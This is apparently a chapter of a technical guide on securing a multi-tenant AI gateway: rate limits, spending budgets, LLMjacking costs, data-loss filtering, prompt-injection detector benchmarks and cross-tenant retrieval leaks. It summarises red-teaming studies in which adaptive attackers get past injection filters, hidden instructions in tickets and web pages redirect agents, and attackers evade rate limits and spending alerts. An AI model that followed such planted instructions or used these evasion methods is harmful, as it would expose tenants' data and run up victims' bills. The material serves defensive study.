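The ninth request is 8,000 tokens short. The bucket refills that much in 4.8 seconds, so the gateway can return a "too many requests" error (HTTP 429) with a retry delay of five seconds. Refunds may free up the space sooner. If an answer uses only 1,000 tokens, the gateway returns the unused 3,000 to the bucket, and three such refunds are enough to let the ninth request in.

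The bucket's size allows a burst on top of the steady rate. Alder could empty a full bucket and then use everything that flows in over the next minute, for a total of nearly 200,000 tokens. If the provider enforces a strict limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the operator needs a smaller bucket and a slower refill. A bucket of 20,000 that refills at 80,000 a minute never lets more than 100,000 through in any minute, but it would admit only one of Alder's requests at a time.

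### How simultaneous requests overshoot

Many simple limiters don't reserve tokens in advance. They let a request through if the tenant is still under its limit, then add the tokens it used once the answer is complete. That works when requests arrive one after another. If Alder sends 40 at once, all 40 go through because the counter is still at zero. Even with short answers of 1,000 tokens, the requests use 360,000 tokens in total against a limit of 100,000.

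Reserving only the input is better but still not enough. Twelve requests of 8,000 input tokens each would fit, and if they all produced full-length answers, the total would be 144,000 tokens.

Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, compared ways of counting tokens on a simulated provider with a hard token cap. Their limiter runs inside the program that calls the provider, before any gateway, but the arithmetic is the same. When answers had random lengths, the provider refused 39.0% of calls if the limiter counted only an estimate from the input, 6.0% if it corrected the count after each answer, and 3.6% if it reserved the worst case up front. Reserving the worst case reduced throughput only slightly because the limiter refunded unused tokens. Calls used 94% of the cap with the refund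 and 74% without it. A real provider would probably refuse more than 39.0% of calls under the estimate-only limiter, since refused calls often count toward the limit and the simulated provider ignored them.

A reservation also fails if the check and the subtraction are separate steps. Suppose 12,000 tokens remain and two copies of the gateway read that number at once. If each approves a 12,000-token request, the bucket ends up 12,000 below zero. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this race by giving several concurrent AI agents one shared budget. The unprotected version exceeded its cap in 30 of 30 runs, while a version with a properly locked counter never did. Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents of agent software overrunning its budget from public GitHub issues. These show that the problem recurs in unrelated projects, but not how common it is.

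To avoid the race, the gateway does the check and the subtraction as one indivisible operation in a store that all its copies share. In Kosorin and colleagues' tests, that operation took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. The shared store can become a bottleneck, though, and it adds a point of failure. Kosorin and colleagues' limiter lets calls through when it can't reach its store. This seems reasonable for dividing up a quota, because the provider still enforces the overall cap, but it would be a bad choice for a spending limit, because there may be no later check to stop the spending.

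Worst-case reservations also tie up money or capacity that nobody uses. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first made the estimate nearly exact but added one to two seconds to each call. Khan also found that the actual cost can exceed the worst-case estimate, because some models do hidden reasoning that the provider bills for and that the maximum answer length does not limit. If a client cancels an answer halfway, the provider may never send the final count. It is then safer for the gateway to keep the whole reservation, because customers could otherwise get free tokens by cancelling early.

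Buckets for each tenant still leave the question of what counts as an equal share of the provider account. Kosorin and colleagues gave three tenants equal rights to a cap of 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second. One sent 800-token requests and the other two sent 80-token requests. With ordinary retries, the heavy tenant got 1.76 times its fair share and the light ones about half of theirs. Their fix was to charge each request for whichever limit it uses up more of:

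share used = max(1 ÷ 60, tokens ÷ 12,000)

Each request counts as the larger of its share of a second's tokens and its share of a second's requests. An 800-token request uses 6.7% of the tokens, so it counts as 6.7%. An 80-token request uses only 0.7% of the tokens but 1.7% of the requests, so it counts as 1.7%, and one large request counts as much as four small ones. Under this rule the heavy tenant got 0.99 of its fair share and the light ones about 0.80.

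### Budgets in money

Token limits control speed. A tenant can stay under 100,000 tokens a minute all month and still run up a bill nobody agreed to, so the gateway also counts money. The cost of a request is

cost = Σ (tokens of kind *k* × price of kind *k*)

where the kinds are new input, output, and input that the provider reads from or writes to its prompt cache. Providers quote prices per million tokens. Take illustrative prices of $3 for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. An Alder request with 2,000 new input tokens, 6,000 cached ones and a 1,000-token answer costs $0.0060 + $0.0018 + $0.0150, or about 2.3 cents. Reserving the worst case for the same request, with nothing cached and a 4,000-token answer, would set aside 8.4 cents.

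PayPal's gateway keeps one running total per person, per model and per period (day, week or month). A budget has no counter of its own. It is a rule for adding up the existing counters, and the gateway works out the sum when a request arrives:

fraction used = (spending on every model the budget covers) ÷ limit

If the fraction reaches 1, the gateway blocks requests for the models that the budget covers, and the others keep working.

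The helpdesk company would keep these totals per tenant. At PayPal, these budgets cover people, and the gateway handles business applications separately. Say that by December 20 Alder has spent $310 on one large model, $45 on another and $20 on a small one. Alder's administrator then asks for a $300 monthly cap on large models. The gateway adds $310 and $45, gets 118% of the limit, and immediately blocks both large models, although the rule didn't exist when Alder spent the money. Alder's agents can still use the small one. Because a new rule can block people as soon as it takes effect, PayPal first runs new budgets in a trial mode that reports what they would have blocked.

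The counters hold dollar amounts at that day's prices, so later price changes don't alter them. The separate usage record also keeps token counts, so the company can calculate what last month would have cost under a renegotiated contract.

PayPal's gateway checks spending before a call and records it after the answer, so the totals leave out requests in progress. A developer near a monthly cap might exceed it by a few dollars, but a program that sends thousands of requests at once could exceed it by much more. Reserving dollars before each call would prevent this, just as reserving tokens does.

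### What stolen access costs

Budgets matter most when someone other than the tenant is spending the money. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking, and Sysdig dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. The thieves mostly resell the access.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports on decoy servers that the security firm Pillar Security ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. A marketplace called silver.inc was selling access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price, and its tests of exposed servers came two to eight hours after public internet scans. These numbers show how quickly thieves find an open server, but not what a victim pays, because decoys have no real customers.

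The newest evidence on what stolen AI access costs is from Google, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026) as reporting fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The thief was supplying a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month. These cases were serious enough for a company to call in investigators, so a typical theft probably costs less.

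That million-dollar theft works out to roughly 17 calls a second at $2 each. PayPal's busiest workload sends nearly 60 times as many requests, so a request limit sized for a large service would have let every call through. A token limit would have restricted the theft. A thief with Alder's virtual key and its 100,000-token bucket can use about 144 million tokens a day, which would cost $2,160 even if all of them were output tokens at $15 per million. A daily budget could reduce that loss further.

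Such limits work only if they apply to the tenant as a whole. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an attacker who got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. If every new virtual key had its own limit, a thief who could create keys in Alder's account could get around the limits by creating more keys. tianpan.co recommends nested limits, in which a key can't exceed its user's allowance, a user can't exceed the team's, and a team can't exceed the organization's.

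Alerts on unusual spending help, but they may come late. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert. Business Standard (2026), reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike, describes "cost harvesting", in which the attacker generates AI traffic just to run up the victim's bill.

A tenant's limits in the gateway also don't apply when a thief uses an upstream credential directly, and many of the largest losses began with stolen cloud credentials or provider keys. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases where thieves used an exposed key within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges. It recommends routing traffic through an AI gateway, which Palo Alto Networks sells, as well as setting spending limits and reviewing every account that can change them. An attacker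 with a developer's privileged account can remove the billing limit and switch off the alerts before running up charges.

The provider's default ceiling may be far too high to help. *Beyond Training* lists a ceiling of $200,000 a month for one provider's top customer tier, and a thief spending $100,000 a day would reach that in two days. If the helpdesk company normally spends $5,000 a month, it should set its own limit with the provider not far above that, from an account that neither the gateway nor any developer's key can change.

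## What can request filtering stop?

A tenant can stay within its budget and still send something that should not reach the model. An Alder agent might paste a customer's card number into a question, or a Birch user might tell the assistant to ignore its instructions. Filters read requests and answers, then block or change them.

A filter's reliability depends on what it looks for. A program can tell for certain whether a request names a permitted model, and it can usually recognize a card number by its format. A trained classifier can only estimate whether a sentence is an attempt to manipulate the model, because that depends on context. Running the filters in that order makes sense because the most certain checks are also the fastest.

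### Exact checks

Exact checks compare one part of a request with a list or a limit. The helpdesk company might give Alder's key these rules:

| Part of the request | Rule for Alder's key | Example of a refused request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint | Chat and embeddings only | Storing a file with the provider |
| Model | `alder-eu` and one small model | `shared-us` |
| Parameters | Answers of at most 4,000 tokens | A maximum length of 100,000 tokens |
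| Tools | `search_documents` and `create_ticket`, with arguments in a fixed format | `delete_ticket` |
| Size | At most 1 MB | A 50 MB request |

The wording of the prompt has no effect on these checks. They fail when somebody writes the wrong rule or forgets one, which is easy to do when a provider adds a new endpoint or parameter. A list of permitted values is safer, as it is for JWT algorithms, because it refuses anything new until an administrator approves it. PayPal's gateway reports how many request fields its translation code does not recognize, so engineers can notice when a provider has changed its API.

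Exact checks on tool calls are useful even after an injection has worked on the model. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, describe BARBICAN, a gateway that compares each outgoing MCP tool call with a registered format. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces a policy on an agent's actions from outside the model. With no defense, attacks on a simulated Slack workspace succeeded 58% of the time. With Progent, the average success rate across the three simulated applications tested was 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for one designed to get around Progent. The second was a single handwritten attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better. A policy also can't prevent misuse of a tool it permits. If Alder's assistant may create tickets, a hidden instruction could still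 make it create a false one.

Checks outside the model can also filter its answers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated attackers that kept adjusting their attempts to extract protected information from a model. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. An output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such filtering is easier when the operator can specify the protected text, such as a password, in advance. It would be much harder to list every sentence in Alder's documents that Birch should not read.

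### Patterns

Card numbers and keys have fixed formats, so a gateway can search for them with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a text. One for keys might match `sk-` followed by at least 20 letters or digits. The last digit of a card number is a check digit that the issuer computes from the others, so the filter can rule out most other 16-digit numbers by checking it. But if Birch gives its orders random 16-digit numbers, about a tenth of them will pass the check by chance, and the filter will mistake them for cards.

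Filter services combine ready-made patterns with the customer's own. AWS's service detects names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, accepts custom regular expressions, and either blocks the request or replaces each match with a tag. Some gateways also let operators write filters in code, though one such feature has let attackers run their own code on the gateway.

Names and dates are harder to filter than card numbers because their format reveals little. A date might be a birthday or the day an order shipped, and pattern rules can't distinguish the two without using the rest of the sentence.

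### How PayPal keeps sensitive data from providers

Data-loss prevention (DLP) filters stop sensitive data from leaving a company. PayPal's gateway applies DLP to the applications whose data requires it. It scans each prompt with pattern rules and a detection model that PayPal trained to use the surrounding context. Both run inside the company, so the scan itself does not send the data to an outsider.

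Suppose an Alder agent types, "Maria Keller, born March 14, 2009, wants a refund to card 4111 1111 1111 1111. Is she old enough to sign for it?" With PayPal's design, the policy for the application can take one of three actions:

| Action | What the provider receives |
| --- | --- |
| Block | Nothing |
| Redact | "(name), born (date), wants a refund to card (number). Is she old enough to sign for it?" |
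| Replace | "Julia Brandt, born August 2, 1987, wants a refund to card 5500 0000 0000 0004. Is she old enough to sign for it?" |

When the gateway replaces values, it keeps the originals until the request ends. If the model's answer mentions Julia Brandt, the gateway changes the name back to Maria Keller before the agent reads it. The provider never receives the values the filter detected, and the conversation still reads normally.

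Sasidharan and colleagues point out that redaction can distort the task, since a model can't apply an age rule to a masked birth date. Replacing the date can be worse if the new one changes the person's age. If a filter replaces the details of Maria, who is 17, with those of Julia, who is 39, a model asked whether she meets a minimum age would wrongly answer yes, and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake.

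Detection can also miss things. Sasidharan and colleagues say DLP reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that no sensitive value gets out, and they use it alongside data classification and contracts with providers. An application's policy also sets its tolerance for false alarms. PayPal's scan fails closed, but WSO2's *aws bedrock guardrail* describes an option that lets requests and answers skip the filter when the filtering service is down.

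### What streaming does to output checks

A gateway that replaces values also has to read the answer, which arrives in pieces. "Julia" may come in one piece and "Brandt" in the next, so the gateway has to hold back any text that could be the start of a replaced value.

This problem is larger for filters that look for harmful content, because they may need several sentences to judge an answer. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second.

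The gateway can hold the whole answer until the filter finishes. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes this as the default when LiteLLM uses the AWS filter. The agent sees an empty screen for ten seconds, then gets all of it at once.

The gateway can instead stream the answer and scan it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the user may receive inappropriate text before the scan catches it. The filter can then block the rest of the answer but can't retract what it has already sent. AWS also doesn't support masking sensitive data in this mode.

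A compromise is to hold one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each finished sentence while the model generates the next, and releases only text that has passed. With 25-token sentences, the agent waits about half a second longer at the start. Across five benchmarks, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On one of the benchmarks, it flagged 88.7% of unsafe answers by the second sentence, compared with 52.8% for a filter that judges each token, at similar false-alarm rates. But wrongly stopping 7.41% of safe answers, about one in 13, would be too high a rate for a helpdesk.

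Checking every token can also slow answers down. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that checking takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per answer when one graphics processor checks 64 answers at once. But all 64 answers advance together in steps of 23.7 milliseconds, so none can move faster than about 42 tokens a second. The filter runs in parallel with the model, so it adds no delay if the model is slower than that, but it would delay the model in this example.

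### A million requests a day

A classifier reads a text and returns a score, often between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, the gateway raises an alert or blocks the request. The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that do.

Suppose the helpdesk service has grown to a million requests a day, 1,000 of them attacks, and its classifier detects 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate requests.

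| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

so more than nine alerts in ten are false. If the helpdesk company's staff spent one minute on each alert, they would need 182 hours a day, or about 23 people working eight-hour shifts. If the gateway blocked every flagged request instead, it would refuse one legitimate question in a hundred.

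Harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alerts. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alerts only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half the alerts real at 95% detection, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%. With only ten attacks a day, about one alert in a thousand would be real at the original false-alarm rate.

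A detector's value depends on how common its target is, a point Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş trace to work by Axelsson in 2000. Many test sets obscure this because they contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. BARBICAN's accuracy of 88.26%, for example, comes from 25,000 prompts split evenly between attacks and harmless text. If it misclassified the same share of harmless requests in real traffic, it would raise about 117,000 false alarms a day.

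### How well injection classifiers work

Liu (2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*) tested fifteen injection detectors on text that AI agents receive from their tools. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled every output that changed as an attack. AgentDojo simulates office, banking and travel tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, which makes τ-bench the closest match to the helpdesk. Liu also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with instructions inserted into them.

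Here are six of the fifteen. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the detection columns use the threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on that benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
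| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score, but it was trained on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs and caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. It also gave the highest possible score to a tool output that read only "Password updated." Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and its training data. Horizon-Labs was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, the same kind of text it had to judge in those benchmarks.

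Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same weakness by training classifiers on 17 datasets and testing them on an eighteenth. The probability that a classifier scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text was 0.996 when the test data came from the same sources as the training data, and 0.912 when it came from a new source.

Even the best false-alarm figures are uncertain. Liu reported no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.9%. The helpdesk company could therefore see anywhere from none to nearly 9,000 false alarms a day.

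Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, found much lower detection rates. The team, from eBay, tested four classifiers on 47,611 examples:

| Classifier | Detection at 1% false alarms | Attacks missed at default threshold | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.2% | 93.2% | 44 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.9% | 90.8% | 46 ms |
| Jev, a hosted decision model | 12.5% | 64.9% | 191 ms |
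| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 8.4% | 17.1% | 3,890 ms |

At a detection rate of 1.2%, a classifier screening the example's million daily requests would catch 12 attacks, miss 988 and still raise 9,990 false alarms. Classifiers would probably do better than this at a helpdesk, however, because 86% of the test attacks came from BIPIA, and some BIPIA "attacks" ask for something harmless, such as a book recommendation. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left those out because a detector is arguably right to let them pass.

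Without them, the results were still poor. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, then tested it on documents containing an instruction to change the model's output, for example by translating it. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of these, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. Biswas also ran these injections, along with scam and misinformation attacks, on two small live models, and a little over 40% worked. The two larger detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the ones that worked.

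On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of 1% or less of being attacks. This undermines a popular design in which the gateway allows inputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a slower judge. Lan and colleagues tested this design with GPT-5.5 as the judge. To get misses down to 1%, the gateway had to send about 92% of inputs to the judge, and the combined system still blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs.

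Delay is another argument against using a large model to check every request. The large-model judge adds almost four seconds, including the network trip to the provider. A small classifier adds about 44 milliseconds, which is eleven times the median delay of PayPal's whole gateway in its benchmark but still little compared with the time a model takes to answer.

### When attackers adapt

All of those attacks came from fixed collections. A real attacker can try something, see it fail and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses against attackers who do that. Against filters, the team used an automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's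 Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A competition with more than 500 human participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. Many successful attacks read like ordinary business notes, so a detector could not flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

A Birch user would have a harder time than the search did, because the gateway doesn't have to reveal the score. The gateway can also count blocked requests and suspend a key that collects too many. But several of these detectors are free to download, so an attacker can practice on a private copy. Suspending keys also doesn't stop someone who hides an instruction in a support ticket, because they don't need a key.

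Two 2026 studies of reworded attacks had different results. Biswas built a program that rewords attacks without access to a detector's internals, and the detector missed nearly all of them. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) had a model reword the instructions on 200 web pages up to eight times each, using the detector's score as feedback. Every page ended up with a low score, but only 3.5% of the attacks worked, because instructions that no longer addressed the AI directly mostly had no effect on it. However, the attacker had few attempts and the target was a small model. In a separate test with the original instructions and no filter, a larger model followed them 57.4% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the small one. A longer search against a more capable model could well succeed more often.

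Nobody has reported adaptive attacks on Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender in these studies, and Liu calls the detection rates upper bounds for that reason.

Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters, so adding more may not stop an attacker. An extra filter may also have little effect on the outcome. In its test, BARBICAN sent 7,453 of 25,000 prompts to a neural classifier because they were borderline. Because BARBICAN blocks borderline prompts by default, a "harmless" verdict from the classifier could release only 152 of them, all of which were attacks. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş substituted a much stronger classifier, the results hardly changed.

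Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. The helpdesk company can therefore reasonably use a classifier to reduce the number of attacks, but having one is a poor reason to relax any check that doesn't depend on recognizing them.

### A threshold for each tenant

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. With Ghadamyari and Habibi's filter as the only defense, 16.8% of attacks succeeded at a threshold of 0.5, and the filter dropped 2.2% of the harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers. At 0.35, 10.2% of attacks succeeded, but the filter dropped 27.4% of those pages.

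Tenants may need different thresholds because their text differs. Alder's manuals are full of commands such as "hold the reset button for five seconds", which a classifier can mistake for instructions to the model. Filtering is harder for a tenant that sells security software, because its tickets quote real attacks. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a proxy for security logs that has to forward a record of a failed login but block the same record if someone has added an instruction to it. The proxy makes an extra model call for each check.

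A threshold chosen on one kind of text may not suit another. Biswas set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. At those thresholds, ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless emails and tables, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5%. The helpdesk company should therefore measure false alarms on each tenant's own traffic before it blocks anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode that reports what the filter finds without acting on it. A small tenant may have too little traffic for a precise estimate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 3,000 harmless requests would produce only about three alarms.

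Who chooses the threshold depends on whom the filter protects. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in Alder's tickets protects mainly Alder, so Alder can decide how many false alarms to accept. A filter that stops customers from abusing the service protects the helpdesk company and the other tenants. If Birch could loosen it, a dishonest Birch administrator could switch it off. The company should set a minimum strictness for such filters that tenants can raise but not lower.

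### Hostile text from the store

A filter on incoming requests can miss the hidden instructions in the support ticket that a member of the public sent to Alder. The gateway scans an agent's question, finds nothing wrong and passes it on. The application then searches the store, and the ticket comes back among the results. The filter worked correctly, but the hostile text entered the prompt after the scan.

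The gateway also carries the call to the model, so it can scan the assembled prompt, including the ticket. This closes the timing gap, and operators who can only filter at the gateway should do it. However, scanning the assembled prompt is much harder than scanning the question.

The prompt mixes the application's instructions with manuals, tickets and the question, and a classifier has to pick out the one instruction that doesn't belong. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 69% of harmless retrieved text, while ProtectAI's detector flagged 7%. A detector that also received the user's question caught 10.6 percentage points more attacks than ProtectAI's, with less than half the false alarms. But it was tested on data from the same collection it was trained on, a setup that Fomin found inflates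 scores. When Liu gave the user's request to a detector whose documentation didn't cover that use, false alarms on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

Labelling the text seems to be a more dependable improvement. The same detector flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when Liu labelled them "other", and 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results. A gateway can use such labels only if the application sends retrieved passages separately from its own instructions.

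Length is another difficulty. Many of these detectors read at most 512 tokens and ignore the rest. The gateway could cut an 8,000-token prompt into 16 parts and scan each, but with a 1% false-alarm rate per part, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

if the alarms are independent. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents. In a task about reviewing papers, three of them flagged every harmless document and two missed every attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but flagged 75% of the harmless documents.

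A filter between the store and the prompt avoids some of these problems because it can read each passage separately and drop one without refusing the whole request. Ghadamyari and Habibi built one and tested it on 1,000 questions about forum pages with planted instructions. With only a warning in the prompt, 27.9% of attacks succeeded. Removing hidden page elements, normalizing characters and asking the model for citations cut this to 13.6%, and adding a small classifier cut it to 5.7%. The classifier took 76 milliseconds per passage and wrongly dropped 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for people.

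Their classifier also worked better on the original web page than on the text extracted from it. A gateway on the model call receives only the extracted text, while the helpdesk application has the original file at upload. If the application scans at upload, it also scans each passage once instead of every time a search returns it, although the company must rescan old documents whenever it improves the detector.

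Cleaning documents without a classifier can make attacks more successful. Some attack pages contained invisible characters that garbled the planted instructions for both the model and filters. When Ghadamyari and Habibi stripped those characters out, successful attacks in that group rose from 1 to 35 out of 109.

Wherever the company puts it, the filter checks what a passage contains, not who owns it. If a search bug puts Birch's returns policy into Alder's prompt, every filter lets it through because the text contains no card number, key or hidden instruction. An ownership check in the store doesn't depend on what the text says, and injected instructions did not bypass such checks in Arceo and Narsing's tests.

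## Why can the gateway not decide which documents a tenant may see?

Whether Alder may see a document depends on who owns it, but a similarity search ranks documents only by how well they match the question. Suppose an Alder support agent asks, "Why would a kettle trip the fuse after descaling?" The search gives each chunk in the shared store a relevance score. With made-up scores, the results might be:

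| Chunk | Owner | Relevance | May Alder see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal note: "Descaler residue on the contacts trips the fuse. Recall under review." | Birch | 0.91 | No |
| Manual: "Descale the kettle every three months." | Alder | 0.78 | Yes |
| Ticket: "Kettle trips the fuse when I overfill it." | Alder | 0.74 | Yes |
| Manual: "Emptying the toaster's crumb tray." | Alder | 0.35 | Yes |

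The agent did nothing wrong, and the question doesn't mention Birch. Birch's note is the best answer in the store, and if the search returns it, Alder learns that a competitor may be about to recall a kettle.

Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap. They define secure retrieval as returning only this set of documents:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

*D* is the set of all documents in the store, *d* is one document, *q* is the question and *u* is the user. θ (theta) is the minimum relevance score. *P* is the authorization predicate, a rule that returns "permit" or "deny" for a user and a document. With θ at 0.7, the first three chunks in the table are relevant enough, but only the two that belong to Alder also pass the permission condition.

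Relevance scoring can't replace the permission condition. If the operator raised θ to 0.85, the search would drop both of Alder's useful chunks and keep Birch's note. Many systems return a fixed number of top-scoring chunks instead of using a threshold, and Birch's note would come first in those too. Keyword search has the same problem because it also ranks by relevance.

### What the gateway has to go on

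When the gateway admits the agent's question, it has the caller's verified identity (*u*), the requested endpoint and model, and the text of the question (*q*). It can't evaluate *P(u, d)* because the search has not run yet, so there is no document *d* to check.

The gateway should not refuse the question, because Alder's staff should be able to ask why a kettle trips a fuse. The same question from the same agent is harmless if the search returns Alder's manual but causes a leak if it returns Birch's note. If Birch uploads its note on Monday evening, a question that was safe that morning causes a leak on Tuesday. Leaks are even harder to predict when an AI agent runs its own searches, because the model may write several queries after the gateway has admitted a single request.

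The gateway can check again when the application sends the assembled prompt to the model. By then the prompt contains Birch's note, usually without its ownership label. The gateway could compare each passage with a table of owners, but the text does not always identify the owner, since Alder and Birch might both have uploaded the same safety sheet from the company that makes their heating elements. The gateway would also need an up-to-date copy of ownership records that the store already holds. Even if the gateway blocked the prompt, the application would already have received Birch's note and may have logged it.

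### Searching with and without a permission check

Arceo and Narsing measured the gap using OGX, an open-source server for AI applications formerly called Llama Stack. They created three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents of about 512 tokens, and made the topics overlap on purpose.

The study compared four versions of the system. Two checked permission during retrieval and two did not. In each pair, the client's software ran the orchestration (searching, assembling the prompt and calling the model) in one version, and the server ran it in the other.

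Each version received 300 questions from users about documents they were allowed to see. It also received 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents. Another 90 probes used prompt injection, such as telling the system to ignore its instructions or claiming a different role. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any chunk the user was not allowed to see.

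Without the permission check, 98 to 100% of the cross-tenant probes leaked. With it, none did, whichever side ran the orchestration. The injection probes gave a similar result:

| Orchestration | Permission check | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time for permitted questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client-run | No | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3.6 s |
| Client-run | Yes | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
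| Server-run | No | 56 of 90 (62%) | 7.5 s |
| Server-run | Yes | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

The 98 to 100% figure describes users who go looking for another tenant's documents. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, where different tenants' documents were almost identical to the search, 52% of queries leaked without a check. Neither number estimates how often an honest question would leak at the helpdesk company, because that depends on how much the tenants' documents overlap. Alder's and Birch's documents overlap in subject, since both companies write about kettles.

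The injected commands don't seem to have caused the leaks, which Arceo and Narsing attribute to ordinary relevance ranking. The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones, perhaps because the extra wording made them poorer matches. Unlike an injection classifier, the permission check doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Asking the authentication server who the caller was took about 14 of those, looking up the tenant's store took about 5, and applying the rule took less than 1. A server that verified a JWT itself could avoid most of the 14. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so users would not notice the delay. The checked versions were slightly faster in the table because the outside model's response times varied by far more than 19 milliseconds.

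### Why the client-run check is still weak

In the client-run version with the check, the result depended on the client calling the search that checks permission. Suppose the helpdesk company let its customers' software run the searches and also had an unchecked search for internal use. If a Birch user could reach the unchecked search, they could modify Birch's software to call it, and documents would leak at the same rates as in an unchecked system. In the server-run version, the client sends a question and the server picks the search. Arceo and Narsing did not test a client that tried to skip the check, but judging from the design, the client-run version seems very unlikely to withstand one.

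Two defenses can stop every attack in a test for very different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two sets of defenses for AI agents that can send money or delete files. One set restricted the parameters of risky actions and allowed them only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. The other told the model to ignore outside instructions and searched for suspicious keywords. No attack succeeded against either set, but the second also blocked every legitimate action, and its success against attacks depended on how the model happened to behave. When Yin kept rewording the attacks, the model proposed the malicious action in 83.3% of cases, and the confirmation check still blocked every one.

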